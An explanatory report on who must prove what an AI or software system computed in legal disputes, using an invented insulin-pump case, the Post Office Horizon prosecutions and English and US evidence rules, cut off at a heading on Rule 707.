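# Who should prove what an AI system actually computes

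## The dispute, and how the law assigns proof

Disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) systems often depend on a fact about what happens inside the system. A woman refused a loan may believe that a scoring program counted her postcode, and the lender may deny it. A newspaper may believe that a chatbot holds copies of its articles. Such facts are hard to establish for a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. A training process sets the weights by working through examples, and reading them does not tell a person what the program will do. If the evidence does not settle the disputed fact, the side that the law requires to prove it loses.

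In this report, the developer is the party that built the system or controls its code, weights and records. The challenger is whoever disputes the developer's account of the system, such as an injured person, a criminal defendant or a regulator.

### An insulin pump at night

In an invented case, a woman with type 1 diabetes wears an insulin pump. A sensor under her skin, made by another company, sends the pump a glucose reading every five minutes, and a neural network in the pump decides how much insulin to give. Insulin lowers glucose, so a dose is dangerous when glucose is already low, meaning below about 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). At 2.05 one morning the pump delivers four units. At 2.50 her husband finds her having a seizure, and the ambulance crew measures her glucose at 34 mg/dL.

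The pump's memory holds the time of every dose. The sensor readings go to the developer's servers, where the record has a gap between 1.40, when the reading was 82 mg/dL and falling, and 2.20, when it was 51 mg/dL.

The patient says that the model had learned to disregard low readings. A model trained on night-time records might well learn to discount sudden lows, because a sleeper who lies on a sensor can make it read falsely low. The developer says that the model used every reading it received, and that the sensor failed and sent a falsely high one. Neither side raises a third possibility, that the software carrying readings from the sensor to the model passed on a value from earlier in the evening.

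### Five claims about what the pump computes

Each side's one-sentence story packs in several claims, and proof of one is not proof of the others.

The simplest kind of claim about what a model computes describes its outputs over a range of inputs, such as that an insulin pump's model orders no extra insulin for any glucose reading below 70. This can be tested by running the model on many inputs, without looking inside it. The developer has a copy of the model and a test bench for doing so, but a patient who owns the pump has no practical way to feed it thousands of made-up readings.

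Whether the running program matches its description is a separate question. Suppose the manual states that the pump stops insulin below 70. Proving that the program in this pump matched that description at 2.05 requires the code and weights installed at that time, and a record showing that they were the ones installed. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, point out that a description of a method typically fits a whole class of programs, which can differ in how they process data or where they set a threshold. Nearly identical training procedures can also produce different systems. The developer holds the code, weights and version history, decides how long to keep them, and may update or retire a model before anyone can examine the version responsible.

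Both sides care most about the causal question of which inputs changed this output. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) lists three questions that an explanation of a decision might answer: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. For the pump, the second question can be tested by loading the same version, restoring its state at 2.05, setting the glucose reading to 55 and seeing whether the four units still come out. The state must be restored because some networks carry information from one moment to the next and, as *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains, can therefore give different outputs for the same input. The replay therefore needs logs of both the inputs and the internal state. If anyone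 has these logs, it is the developer, and here the crucial readings are missing.

Good average performance is a poor substitute for that experiment. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, trained five networks to forecast glucose from the pump records of 25 people. None of the networks set doses. When the records included the pump's background insulin, the median errors half an hour ahead were all between 15.8 and 17.5 mg/dL. The researchers then added two units of insulin to the input at moments of high glucose. A network passed if its forecast fell or stayed the same. Their own design, which ties the network to a physiological equation during training, passed 85 percent of these tests. The other four passed 71, 41, 11 and 1 percent. One likely reason for the failures is that automatic pumps give insulin when glucose is already rising, so more insulin goes with higher glucose in the records.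 The scoring matters for the patient's complaint, because a network that did not respond to the added insulin at all would have scored 100 percent. Detecting that requires measuring how far the forecast moves, which the researchers also did.

The patient's statement that the model "had learned to disregard" low readings goes beyond causal influence to claim something about the internal procedure or stored content that produced the dose. Two pumps might both give four units on a reading of 55 for different reasons. In one, training might have built in a discount for sudden lows at night. The other's training records might have contained so few lows that its output in that range was largely arbitrary. Replaying the night would not show which explanation was right. The training data would help, and examining the weights and internal states might too, though the reliability of the methods for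 doing so is a separate question. The developer holds all of this material, but Fernández Llorca and colleagues observe that even a system's creators may find it impossible to work out how its code, parameters and data combine into a decision.

Finally, somebody may claim that the model has an aim or tendency, for instance that it accepts rare dangerous lows in exchange for a better average. One bad night is almost no evidence of that. Better evidence would be the target the developer set in training, the internal documents discussing it, and the dosing records of thousands of users. Only the developer has these in bulk. The word "aim" is also ambiguous. It can mean what the developer rewarded in training or a consistent tendency in the outputs, and a model's behaviour can differ from what its training was meant to reward.

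### One failure against many successes

Suppose the developer claims that the model never orders insulin on a reading below 70. A single authentic log entry showing such an order would disprove the claim, but it can't be proved by any number of nights without one.

If a system fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 clean tests rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above one in a thousand. A pump that makes a decision every five minutes makes 96 in an eight-hour night. At one failure per thousand decisions, it would still go wrong about once every ten nights.

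That is the favourable case, because the formula assumes that the tests resemble real use. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained take in 36 successive glucose readings. If each reading can be any of 300 values, there are about 10⁸⁹ possible histories. Most would never occur in a living person, but no test programme covers the rest, so tests can miss a fault that appears only when glucose falls steeply after midnight.

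A challenger trying to prove a specific failure faces a related difficulty. Fernández Llorca and colleagues imagine a street-cleaning robot that runs into a pushchair parked in front of a banner of similar colours. They assume that the defendant cooperates and supplies documentation, training data and logs. An expert might then show that the pushchair was missing from the robot's list of detected objects. Showing why is harder, and the manufacturer can respond with a rerun of almost the same scene, in slightly different light, in which the robot behaves correctly. That rerun is evidence about how often the robot fails, but it does not settle whether the robot failed on this occasion.

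The pump's developer can reply in the same way, by feeding the model a reading of 55 in front of the judge and showing that the pump delivers no insulin. That would disprove the claim that the model always disregards low readings, but not the claim that it disregards a sudden low at night. A patient who has never had access to the model cannot know which claim to allege.

### Two burdens and three standards

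A judge must deliver a judgment even when the answer is unclear, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) describes, whereas a scientist who cannot tell whether a sensor failed may say so and wait for better data. In *In re B (Children) (Care Proceedings: Standard of Proof)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann explained that the law gives a disputed fact a value of either 1 or 0, and that if doubt remains, the burden of proof determines which.

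"Burden of proof" covers two duties that even lawyers confuse. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for an issue to be considered. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if all the evidence leaves the decision-maker unconvinced. Méndez (2003), in *Presumptions and Burden of Proof*, criticises California's evidence code for using "burden of proof" to mean only the burden of persuasion.

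In a jury trial, the judge decides whether the challenger has met the burden of production. The test is whether a reasonable jury could find the fact from the challenger's evidence, viewed in its most favourable light. If not, the issue ends there. A patient who has only the dose log and the hospital notes might well fail this test on the claim that the model had learned to disregard lows. With an expert's report, she would probably reach the jury, but she could still lose.

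By default, the person who brings a claim must prove it. The US Supreme Court restated that rule in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a special education dispute that JURIST reported in *Special education burden of proof ruling* (2005), and added that the rule has exceptions. A textbook section, Carolina Academic Press's *§ 4.02 Allocation of Burdens* (2018), traces the allocation of burdens to policy, possession of the evidence and probabilities. On possession, it quotes a principle that a litigant should not ordinarily have to establish facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". Under the default, the patient would have to prove the claim. Much of the dispute over AI systems concerns how much weight to give the principle, which would favor placing the burden on the developer.

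How sure the decision-maker must be is the standard of proof. Three are common:

- preponderance of the evidence, or balance of probabilities: the fact is more likely than not;
- clear and convincing evidence, an intermediate standard in American law;
- proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard.

Leggatt (2023), in *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, gives the classic reasons for the difference. Convicting an innocent person is a grave injustice, and acquitting a guilty one is no comparable injustice, so criminal law leans towards acquittal. In a claim for money the two sides' rights are symmetrical, and fairness asks that the risk of error fall on them evenly. (A formula that sets the cost of one error against the cost of the other makes the same thought exact.)

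Who must prove a fact is a separate question from how strong the proof must be, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) shows. Sales representatives had sued a food distributor for overtime pay. The law already required the employer to prove that they fell within an exemption. The representatives argued that it should have to do so by clear and convincing evidence, partly because the employer controls much of the evidence. The Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that employers also hold most of the evidence in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies. A higher standard needs a statute, a constitutional requirement or something like unusual coercive action by the government against an individual. On that reasoning, a developer's control of the logs may be a ground for making it carry the burden of proof or open its files, but it does not raise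 the standard of proof.

### Presumptions, and how much they move

A rebuttable presumption treats a fact as true once certain other facts are shown, until the other side disproves it. In Méndez's example, a sender proves that he correctly addressed and posted a letter, and the law presumes that it arrived. If the recipient then testifies that it never came, lawyers disagree about what follows.

Under the view named after the nineteenth-century scholar James Bradley Thayer, the presumption now disappears, because it shifted only the burden of production. The sender must persuade the jury that the letter arrived, and can rely on whatever inferences the posting supports. Under the rival view, named after Edmund Morgan, the presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the recipient must persuade the jury that the letter did not arrive. Méndez finds both types in California law. The presumption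 that a posted letter arrived is a Thayer presumption. A driver faces a Morgan presumption if he breaks a traffic ordinance meant to prevent the kind of injury that followed, and he must then persuade the jury that he took due care.

*Presumptions and the New Rules of Evidence in Minnesota* (Thompson, 1976) describes the three drafts Congress considered in the 1970s for Rule 301, the federal rule on presumptions. The Supreme Court's advisory committee wanted presumptions to shift the burden of persuasion. The House of Representatives wanted the jury to treat a presumption as evidence, which critics thought impossible because nobody knows how to weigh a legal rule against a witness. The Senate's draft, which followed Thayer's view, became law. Opponents call the result the "bursting bubble". They argue that fairness, probability and public policy are reasons for placing the burden of persuasion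 as well as for creating presumptions, so a presumption that rests on them should not disappear at the first contrary witness. Thompson concedes some of this but still finds the Senate's rule the most workable, because it spares juries the "mental gymnastics" of a burden that shifts halfway through their deliberations.

States differ on the effect of a presumption. The Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* follows the federal text. The Indiana Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (2014) also leaves the burden of persuasion on the party that originally had it, but lets a presumption keep its effect after the court receives contrary evidence.

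Suppose that if the pump delivers extra insulin while the wearer's glucose is low, and the developer cannot produce the readings, the court presumes that the model disregarded them. An engineer then testifies for the developer that the model responded to low readings in every test. Under Thayer's view, that testimony ends the presumption, and the patient must persuade the jury that the model disregarded the readings, though she has never seen inside the network. Under Morgan's view, the developer must persuade the jury that the model did not disregard them, and an engineer whom the jury only half believes will not be enough.

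This difference already affects proposals about AI. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), which concerns models trained through several generations of AI output, proposes a presumption that would require a developer to produce evidence of a clean lineage or a curative rebuild. The paper accepts that under Rule 301 this would shift only the burden of production. An ordinary presumption in federal court therefore cannot make the developer carry the risk of doubt, so the paper also asks courts to treat clean lineage and curative rebuild as affirmative defences, which the defendant must prove. It cites patent law, where an accused infringer can have to prove that it used a different process.

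### What the court may hear, and who must hand it over

Admissibility determines whether the court may consider a piece of evidence, and weight is how much that evidence counts once admitted. Suppose the patient's expert claims to have found a component inside the network that suppresses night-time lows. The judge first decides whether the jury should hear about it. Under the *Frye* test, which some American states use, that depends on whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts the underlying science. If the judge admits the finding, the jury may still give it little weight. Exclusion is worse for the party offering the evidence, because a party whose only evidence on an issue is excluded has failed to meet the burden of production.

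Disclosure, called discovery in the United States, requires a party to hand over evidence to the other side. In US federal courts, it depends on whether the evidence is relevant and whether the cost of producing it is proportional to the needs of the case. Courts can also divide that cost between the parties. Cen and colleagues cite *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a discrimination suit in which the employer's emails were stored on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The court had some tapes sampled first, then allowed the restoration and made the employee who wanted the emails pay part of the cost.

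Files alone may not help the patient much. Cen and colleagues identify seven things that are unevenly shared in AI cases. A court can order a party to disclose four of them: the model, the data, the documentation and the logs. The other three are expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. Cen and colleagues also describe a circular problem in which the challenger cannot justify a request for access without the information that access would provide.

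An adverse inference is a conclusion drawn against a party because it withheld or destroyed evidence. A jury may infer that the readings missing from the forty-minute gap were low if the developer's staff deleted them after the patient complained, but not if her home internet connection dropped. The inference strengthens the patient's case, but she still has the burden of proof and can fail to meet it. Cen and colleagues suggest that a developer for whom secrecy is paramount might offer to accept such an inference instead of opening its system, so that keeping the system secret would at least weaken its case.

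### The same evidence with the burden moved

The court has the dose log, the gap, the readings on either side of it, the ambulance crew's measurement and two experts who disagree. The judge believes neither expert fully and ends the trial unable to say whether the model used the low readings. On the same evidence, the patient gets nothing if she carries the burden of persuasion on that question, but the developer pays if it carries the burden.

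On a single yes-or-no question under the "more likely than not" standard, the burden of proof decides the outcome only when the evidence is exactly balanced. Leggatt finds it hard to imagine a judge reaching an exact tie, since nobody can measure the strength of evidence so finely. Under a stricter standard, the burden decides more cases. If "clear and convincing" meant 75 percent, whichever side carried the burden would lose whenever the probability that the claim was true fell between 25 and 75 percent.

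Rival explanations also make the burden of proof decisive in more cases, even at the ordinary standard of more likely than not. Say the judge thinks it 45 percent likely that the model disregarded low readings, 35 percent that the sensor failed and 20 percent that the connecting software passed on an old value. The patient loses if she must prove her explanation, and the developer loses if it must prove that the sensor failed, because neither explanation is more than 50 percent likely. The judge may not simply pick the likelier one. In *Rhesa Shipping Co SA v Edmonds (The Popi M)* (1985), a trial judge had chosen between two very improbable theories of how a ship came to have a hole in its hull. The House of Lords held that he should have considered finding the cause unproven, and that the shipowners had failed to meet their burden of proof.

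The exact wording of what each side must prove matters as much as who must prove it. If the developer only had to disprove the patient's explanation, and not establish its own, it would succeed at 55 percent. If the patient only had to show that some part of the developer's product went wrong, either the model or the connecting software, the patient would succeed at 65 percent.

The order of the questions can also change the result. Leggatt recounts a case about a baby whose oxygen supply in hospital might have been switched off, deliberately by the mother or accidentally by a student nurse, or might never have been off. Counsel asked the judge to decide first whether the supply was off, and then who had switched it off. The judge used illustrative figures to show the danger. If there was a 55 percent chance that the supply was off and, if it was, a 60 percent chance that the nurse was responsible,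 the overall chance that she was responsible was 33 percent, yet the two-step method would have produced a finding against her. In the pump case, the patient's explanation has a 45 percent chance of being right, so she loses when the judge considers all three explanations together. If the judge first found as a fact that the sensor worked (65 percent) and only then asked what went wrong, the chance would become 45/65, or 69 percent, and she would win on the same evidence. Leggatt would rather judges kept such numbers out of their reasoning, because they suggest a precision that the evidence rarely has.

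According to a guide from the Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, the burden of proof matters only when the tribunal cannot make a finding on the evidence. Sumption (2018), giving judgment in the UK Supreme Court on damaged cargo, said that courts very rarely decide facts on the burden of proof. In ordinary litigation, the trial judge can usually find some persuasive evidence, however slight, to settle the question. That is less likely in the pump case, because the readings that would settle it are gone. What remains is a set of weights that the patient does not have and that the developer may be unable to interpret.

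## The view that the challenger must prove a fault

On the most traditional view of the pump case, the patient loses and ought to lose. She is asking a court to take money from the developer, so she has to show that its product was at fault. If an allegation alone were enough, anyone who had a seizure while wearing a pump could force the developer to prove that its product was not at fault. The developer might also have to prove something that testing cannot prove, such as that the model never gives a wrong dose.

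Supporters also argue that most machines work most of the time, and that a court can rely on this common experience without hearing evidence of it. English judges had long presumed that traffic lights and speedometers were working properly unless somebody gave a reason to doubt it. The presumption saves people from having to prove what nobody seriously disputes, much as courts presume that a posted letter arrived.

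The argument that has most influenced governments is practical. In April 2024 Viscount Camrose, then a minister, told the House of Lords that "almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent", and that changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records that Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, later read his words back to the House. She answered that evidence so pervasive could hardly be allowed to stay above the law. But if the prosecution had to prove the reliability of every till, phone network and police database, it would need a witness for each, including in the many cases where the record is right and the defendant knows it. A guilty driver, for example, could demand an engineer's testimony in the hope that no engineer would appear.

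### From section 69 to the presumption

England once had the opposite rule. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer-produced document inadmissible as evidence of the facts it stated unless the party relying on it showed two things. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been "operating properly" at all material times, or that any fault did not affect the document.

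The courts made the test easier to pass than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills were working. It held that a witness familiar with a computer's operation could usually give this evidence, and that an expert would rarely be necessary.

In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform, proposed repealing section 69 without replacing it. It thought the section missed the main source of error, people entering wrong data. It also saw that a party who had only received a printout might be unable to vouch for the computer that produced it. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and from 2000 the courts applied the common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time.

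The presumption is rebuttable. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), once someone shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was. It is a Thayer presumption, like the one about the posted letter, so the challenger needs some evidence of a fault but does not have to prove one. Even that much evidence is hard to get for somebody who can see only the screen.

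### Post Office Horizon

Horizon was the accounting system that the Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu and its British subsidiary ICL built it. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches. Horizon logged each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The subpostmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster pay it.

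Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. In the Dalmellington fault, named after the Scottish branch where it came to light in 2015, the screen for recording a cash delivery failed to close, and each further press of the enter key recorded the same delivery again. A clerk who had taken in £8,000 ended up with £32,000 on the system, an apparent shortfall of £24,000. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, saw a deficit of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions.

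Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, rang the helpline repeatedly about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he represented himself. In 2007 the judge held that, because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He could not, and a costs bill of about £321,000 bankrupted him. That burden came from the law on signed accounts, not the presumption about computers, but it too left him to prove a fault.

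The presumption had a similar effect in the criminal courts. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's faults. Without them, her expert could suggest how the system might have failed but could not show that it had. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when she went to prison. Many other cases never reached a jury. A branch could not start a new accounting period in Horizon with an open shortfall, so some subpostmasters signed accounts that they knew did not match the cash. They then pleaded guilty to false accounting, often after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge.

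Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions itself, since English law allows private prosecutions. The Department for Work and Pensions, with the Post Office's support, prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefits fraud (Computer Weekly, *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*, 2026).

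The system's faults came out in a civil action by about 550 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates. Mr Justice Fraser gave the two main judgments in 2019. In the first, on the contracts, he held that the Post Office owed subpostmasters a duty of good faith, and that a subpostmaster who signed the accounts while disputing a shortfall through the helpline had not accepted the debt. In the second, on the software, he found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. He found the version in use by the time of the trial much more robust.

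In *Hamilton v Post Office Ltd* (2021) the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or to disclose what it knew. By insisting that the system was reliable, the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. It treated any shortfall Horizon showed as a real loss and left the accused to prove that no money was missing. Appeals were slow, so Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed other convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as a class. The Act covers offences such as theft, fraud and false accounting, allegedly committed between 1996 and 2018 in branches that used Horizon. It excludes convictions from prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions and those the Court of Appeal had already considered.

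Defenders of the presumption can fairly reply that prosecutors already had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, and that the Post Office broke it. If Misra's lawyers had received the error records, they could have rebutted the presumption. Section 69 might not have protected anyone either. Fujitsu's standard witness statements still used the section's language years after its repeal, saying that the system had been operating properly at all material times. A court might well have accepted such a statement under the old rule.

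The reply explains what went wrong in these trials, but it also makes the presumption depend on the honesty and diligence of the party that benefits from it. Horizon also shows that two principles within the traditional view can conflict. Because the Post Office brought the cases, the principle that whoever brings a claim must prove it would have required it to prove that money was missing, but the presumption about machines let it avoid doing so. In the pump case, both principles put the burden on the patient, who is both the claimant and the person disputing the machine. When a developer sues or prosecutes based on its own system's output, only the presumption about machines works in its favor.

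### The attempt at reform

The Ministry of Justice asked in January 2025 whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. In its call for evidence, it proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI, and leaving out what a device merely captures or records. The reform would cover accounting systems and automated fraud detectors, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readouts. Excluding breathalysers is odd in principle, because the device calculates its result from a measurement, but it makes more sense as a way to keep a high-volume offence out of the reform.

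One academic response, *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, called both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because criminal justice now uses models whose outputs are probabilities. A neural network can run exactly as its developer built it, with no crash or corrupted file, and still give a wrong answer. A presumption that it was "operating correctly" might mean only that the program ran as designed, which would be little evidence that the output was true.

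The consultation closed in April 2025, and the following year peers were still asking about its outcome. They tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill instead. On 11 February 2026, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti moved Amendment 61, which would have reinstated section 69 and repealed the provision that abolished it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*). The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the change in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). Chakrabarti argued that the presumption reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases and that a lone defendant could not "look in the black box". She withdrew the amendment after the minister, Baroness Levitt, hinted at a compromise.

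On 10 March Chakrabarti returned with Amendment 21, which dealt much better with the objection about cost. Parallel Parliament has the full text. A court could admit computer evidence in any of three situations:

- nobody challenged it;
- in the court's view, nobody could reasonably challenge it;
- the court was "reasonably satisfied of the reliability of the evidence".

The proposal would have required rules of court to give a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence and to list the factors relevant to its reliability and weight. It would also have removed the common-law presumption. An undisputed till receipt would have needed no further proof, and the prosecution would have needed an engineer's evidence only when someone raised a reasonable doubt about the machine.

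Levitt preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, according to Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters and had met her about the amendment. He also read out part of a letter in which she wrote that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German courts rely on a system's output only if the system has passed formal tests, and that India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. Arbuthnot remarked that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. That is some evidence against the argument from cost, but a sentence on each country doesn't show how strictly judges apply the rules or what compliance costs.

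Others in the debate doubted that new court rules would be enough. Kidron asked how a person could contest a glitch "without having proper access to the system" (Parallel Parliament). Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, pointed to Capture, the floppy-disk program that some branches had used before Horizon. The Post Office was opposing the first Capture case, which was on its way to the Court of Appeal. Chakrabarti withdrew Amendment 21 too, trusting the minister to follow through. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026).

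The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedural rules for the criminal courts, considered the matter on 1 May. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, refer to the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked correctly. The committee approved a narrower draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. The draft was meant to promote compliance with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003: section 117, on business records, and section 129, on machine statements that depend on information supplied by a person. Section 129 requires proof that the information was accurate, but expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. Better compliance would therefore help much more when a clerk typed in the wrong figure than when the program duplicated a correct one.

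Even that draft had not become law by the autumn. The committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June and mostly in force from 5 October, do not amend the part on hearsay, where such a change would belong. At its June meeting, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law (*Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*). The presumption about computers is also common law, so by the same reasoning new rules could require notice or more information about a system, but only a statute or a decision of the higher courts could abolish the presumption. In late 2026, therefore, English criminal courts still presume that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary.

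### What "usually works" does and doesn't show

Parliament mostly debated cost. The other premise, that machines usually work, can be checked with some arithmetic. The figures here are invented because nobody has reliable ones for Horizon.

Take 100,000 branch-months, meaning one month's accounts from one branch, 100,000 times over. Suppose the software creates a false shortfall in 0.1 percent of them, and somebody steals from the branch in 0.05 percent. That gives 100 false shortfalls and 50 real ones. The software is right 99.9 percent of the time, yet it is to blame for two thirds of the shortfalls:

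P(software error | shortfall) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0005) = 2/3

The premise describes how often the accounts go wrong across all branches, but the court needs to know how often the software is to blame when a branch shows a shortfall. That depends just as much on how rare theft is. For a shortfall alone to make theft 95 percent likely, the software could produce only about 2.6 false shortfalls in the 100,000 branch-months, so it would have to be right more than 99.997 percent of the time.

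The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If half the software errors produced surpluses instead of shortfalls, there would be 50 false shortfalls and 50 thefts. If software still caused 100 shortfalls but clerks' honest mistakes caused another 200, theft would explain only 50 out of 350, or 14 percent. Other evidence matters too, such as a subpostmaster's unexplained spending. Repeated shortfalls can be weaker evidence of theft than they seem, because software errors at one branch are often not independent. If they were, three errors in three given months would have a probability of one in a billion, but the same faulty terminal or sequence of key presses can produce the same error month after month.

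The Post Office made a version of this mistake in the 2019 trial. Its expert, Robert Worden, spread the estimated effect of Horizon's bugs over roughly three million monthly branch accounts and concluded that a bug was very unlikely to explain any one claimant's losses. Fraser rejected the analysis. The claimants were in court because their accounts had not balanced, so they were not a random sample of branches.

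So the presumption is reasonable for the many records that reach court with no sign of trouble, and weak for a record that is itself the only sign of wrongdoing. For the pump, the same arithmetic could support either side. The patient is in court because of one bad night, so thousands of good nights on other people's pumps are little evidence of its cause. But glucose sensors also fail, and if they send falsely high readings far more often than the model ignores true low ones, the developer's explanation is more likely. Estimating those two rates requires the developer's records from thousands of users.

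## The view that whoever relies on a system's output must show it is reliable

English courts presume that a computer was working until somebody produces evidence that it was not. A rival view is that a party relying on a machine's output must first show that the output is reliable, whichever side brought the case. Under that rule, the Post Office, which relied on Horizon's figures, would have had to satisfy a judge that they were reliable before any jury saw them.

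One argument for this view is that the party relying on an output chose the tool and can usually question the supplier or commission a test. The other side often first sees the output during the lawsuit and cannot cross-examine it. American courts have also required something similar of human experts for a century, and it would be odd for a conclusion to escape scrutiny because a machine reached it instead of a person.

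### From a lie detector to Rule 702

James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted an expert to testify that he had passed an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and in *Frye v. United States* (1923) the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, holding that the principle behind scientific testimony must have gained "general acceptance" in its field. This standard suits judges without scientific training, who only have to find out what the specialists think. But it excludes a sound new method until specialists accept it, and if most people in a field sell the method, their acceptance is enough to admit it even when it is unsound.

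The Supreme Court replaced the test in federal courts seventy years later. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's limb defects. More than 30 published studies had found no such effect in humans, and the families' experts relied on animal tests, chemical comparisons and a reanalysis of the published data. The lower courts excluded the experts under *Frye*. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced *Frye*, and that the judge must decide whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the dispute. It suggested several factors:

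- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has;
- peer review and publication;
- the known or potential rate of error;
- standards that control how people apply the method;
- general acceptance, which now counts as one factor among the others.

No single factor is decisive. The new test was more flexible than the old one but not necessarily more lenient, since the appeals court excluded the families' experts again when the case came back.

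*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on technical skill or experience. A tyre on a minivan had burst, killing a passenger. The family's expert examined the tyre by eye and touch for four signs that the owner had driven on it underinflated. If he found fewer than two, he concluded that a defect had caused the failure. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony because nothing showed that this way of ruling out underinflation was reliable. An engineer would be reasoning in much the same way if they found no bug in an insulin pump's software and concluded that the sensor must have failed.

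Since December 2023, the text of Rule 702, the federal rule on expert witnesses, has required the party offering the testimony to show the judge that it more likely than not meets four conditions. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, traces this standard to a 1987 Supreme Court decision. He explains that many courts had nonetheless treated the conditions as questions of how much weight the testimony deserved, and so left doubtful methods to the jury.

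Furman chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules. The committee now proposes to add the same standard to Rule 104(a), so that it would apply to preliminary questions throughout the rules unless a particular rule provides otherwise. The public has until 15 February 2027 to comment, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026).

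### Output without an expert

Rule 702 covers an expert who uses an AI tool to reach an opinion, but it does not clearly cover the tool's output when no expert testifies. Furman gives the example of an operator who runs a facial recognition program without understanding it and then presents the match to the jury. A party can also authenticate output under Rule 902(13) with a written certificate instead of a witness.

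The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the culprit. The hearsay rule would generally keep out the same statement if it came from a neighbour. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the hearsay rule's remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which can't be done with a program.

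The remaining requirement is authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it claims. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that it "produces an accurate result". The judge need only decide that a reasonable jury could find the result accurate. If a judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a system is reliable, but accepts that a reasonable juror might put it above 50 percent, the output passes Rule 901, though it would fail Rule 702.

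The *Texas Law Review* essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authentication with reliability. The committee's reporter, the professor who drafts its proposals, warned in October 2025 that abolishing the provision could make it harder to authenticate simple machine records. The committee tried instead to keep the provision and add a reliability test.

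### The first draft of Rule 707 and its critics

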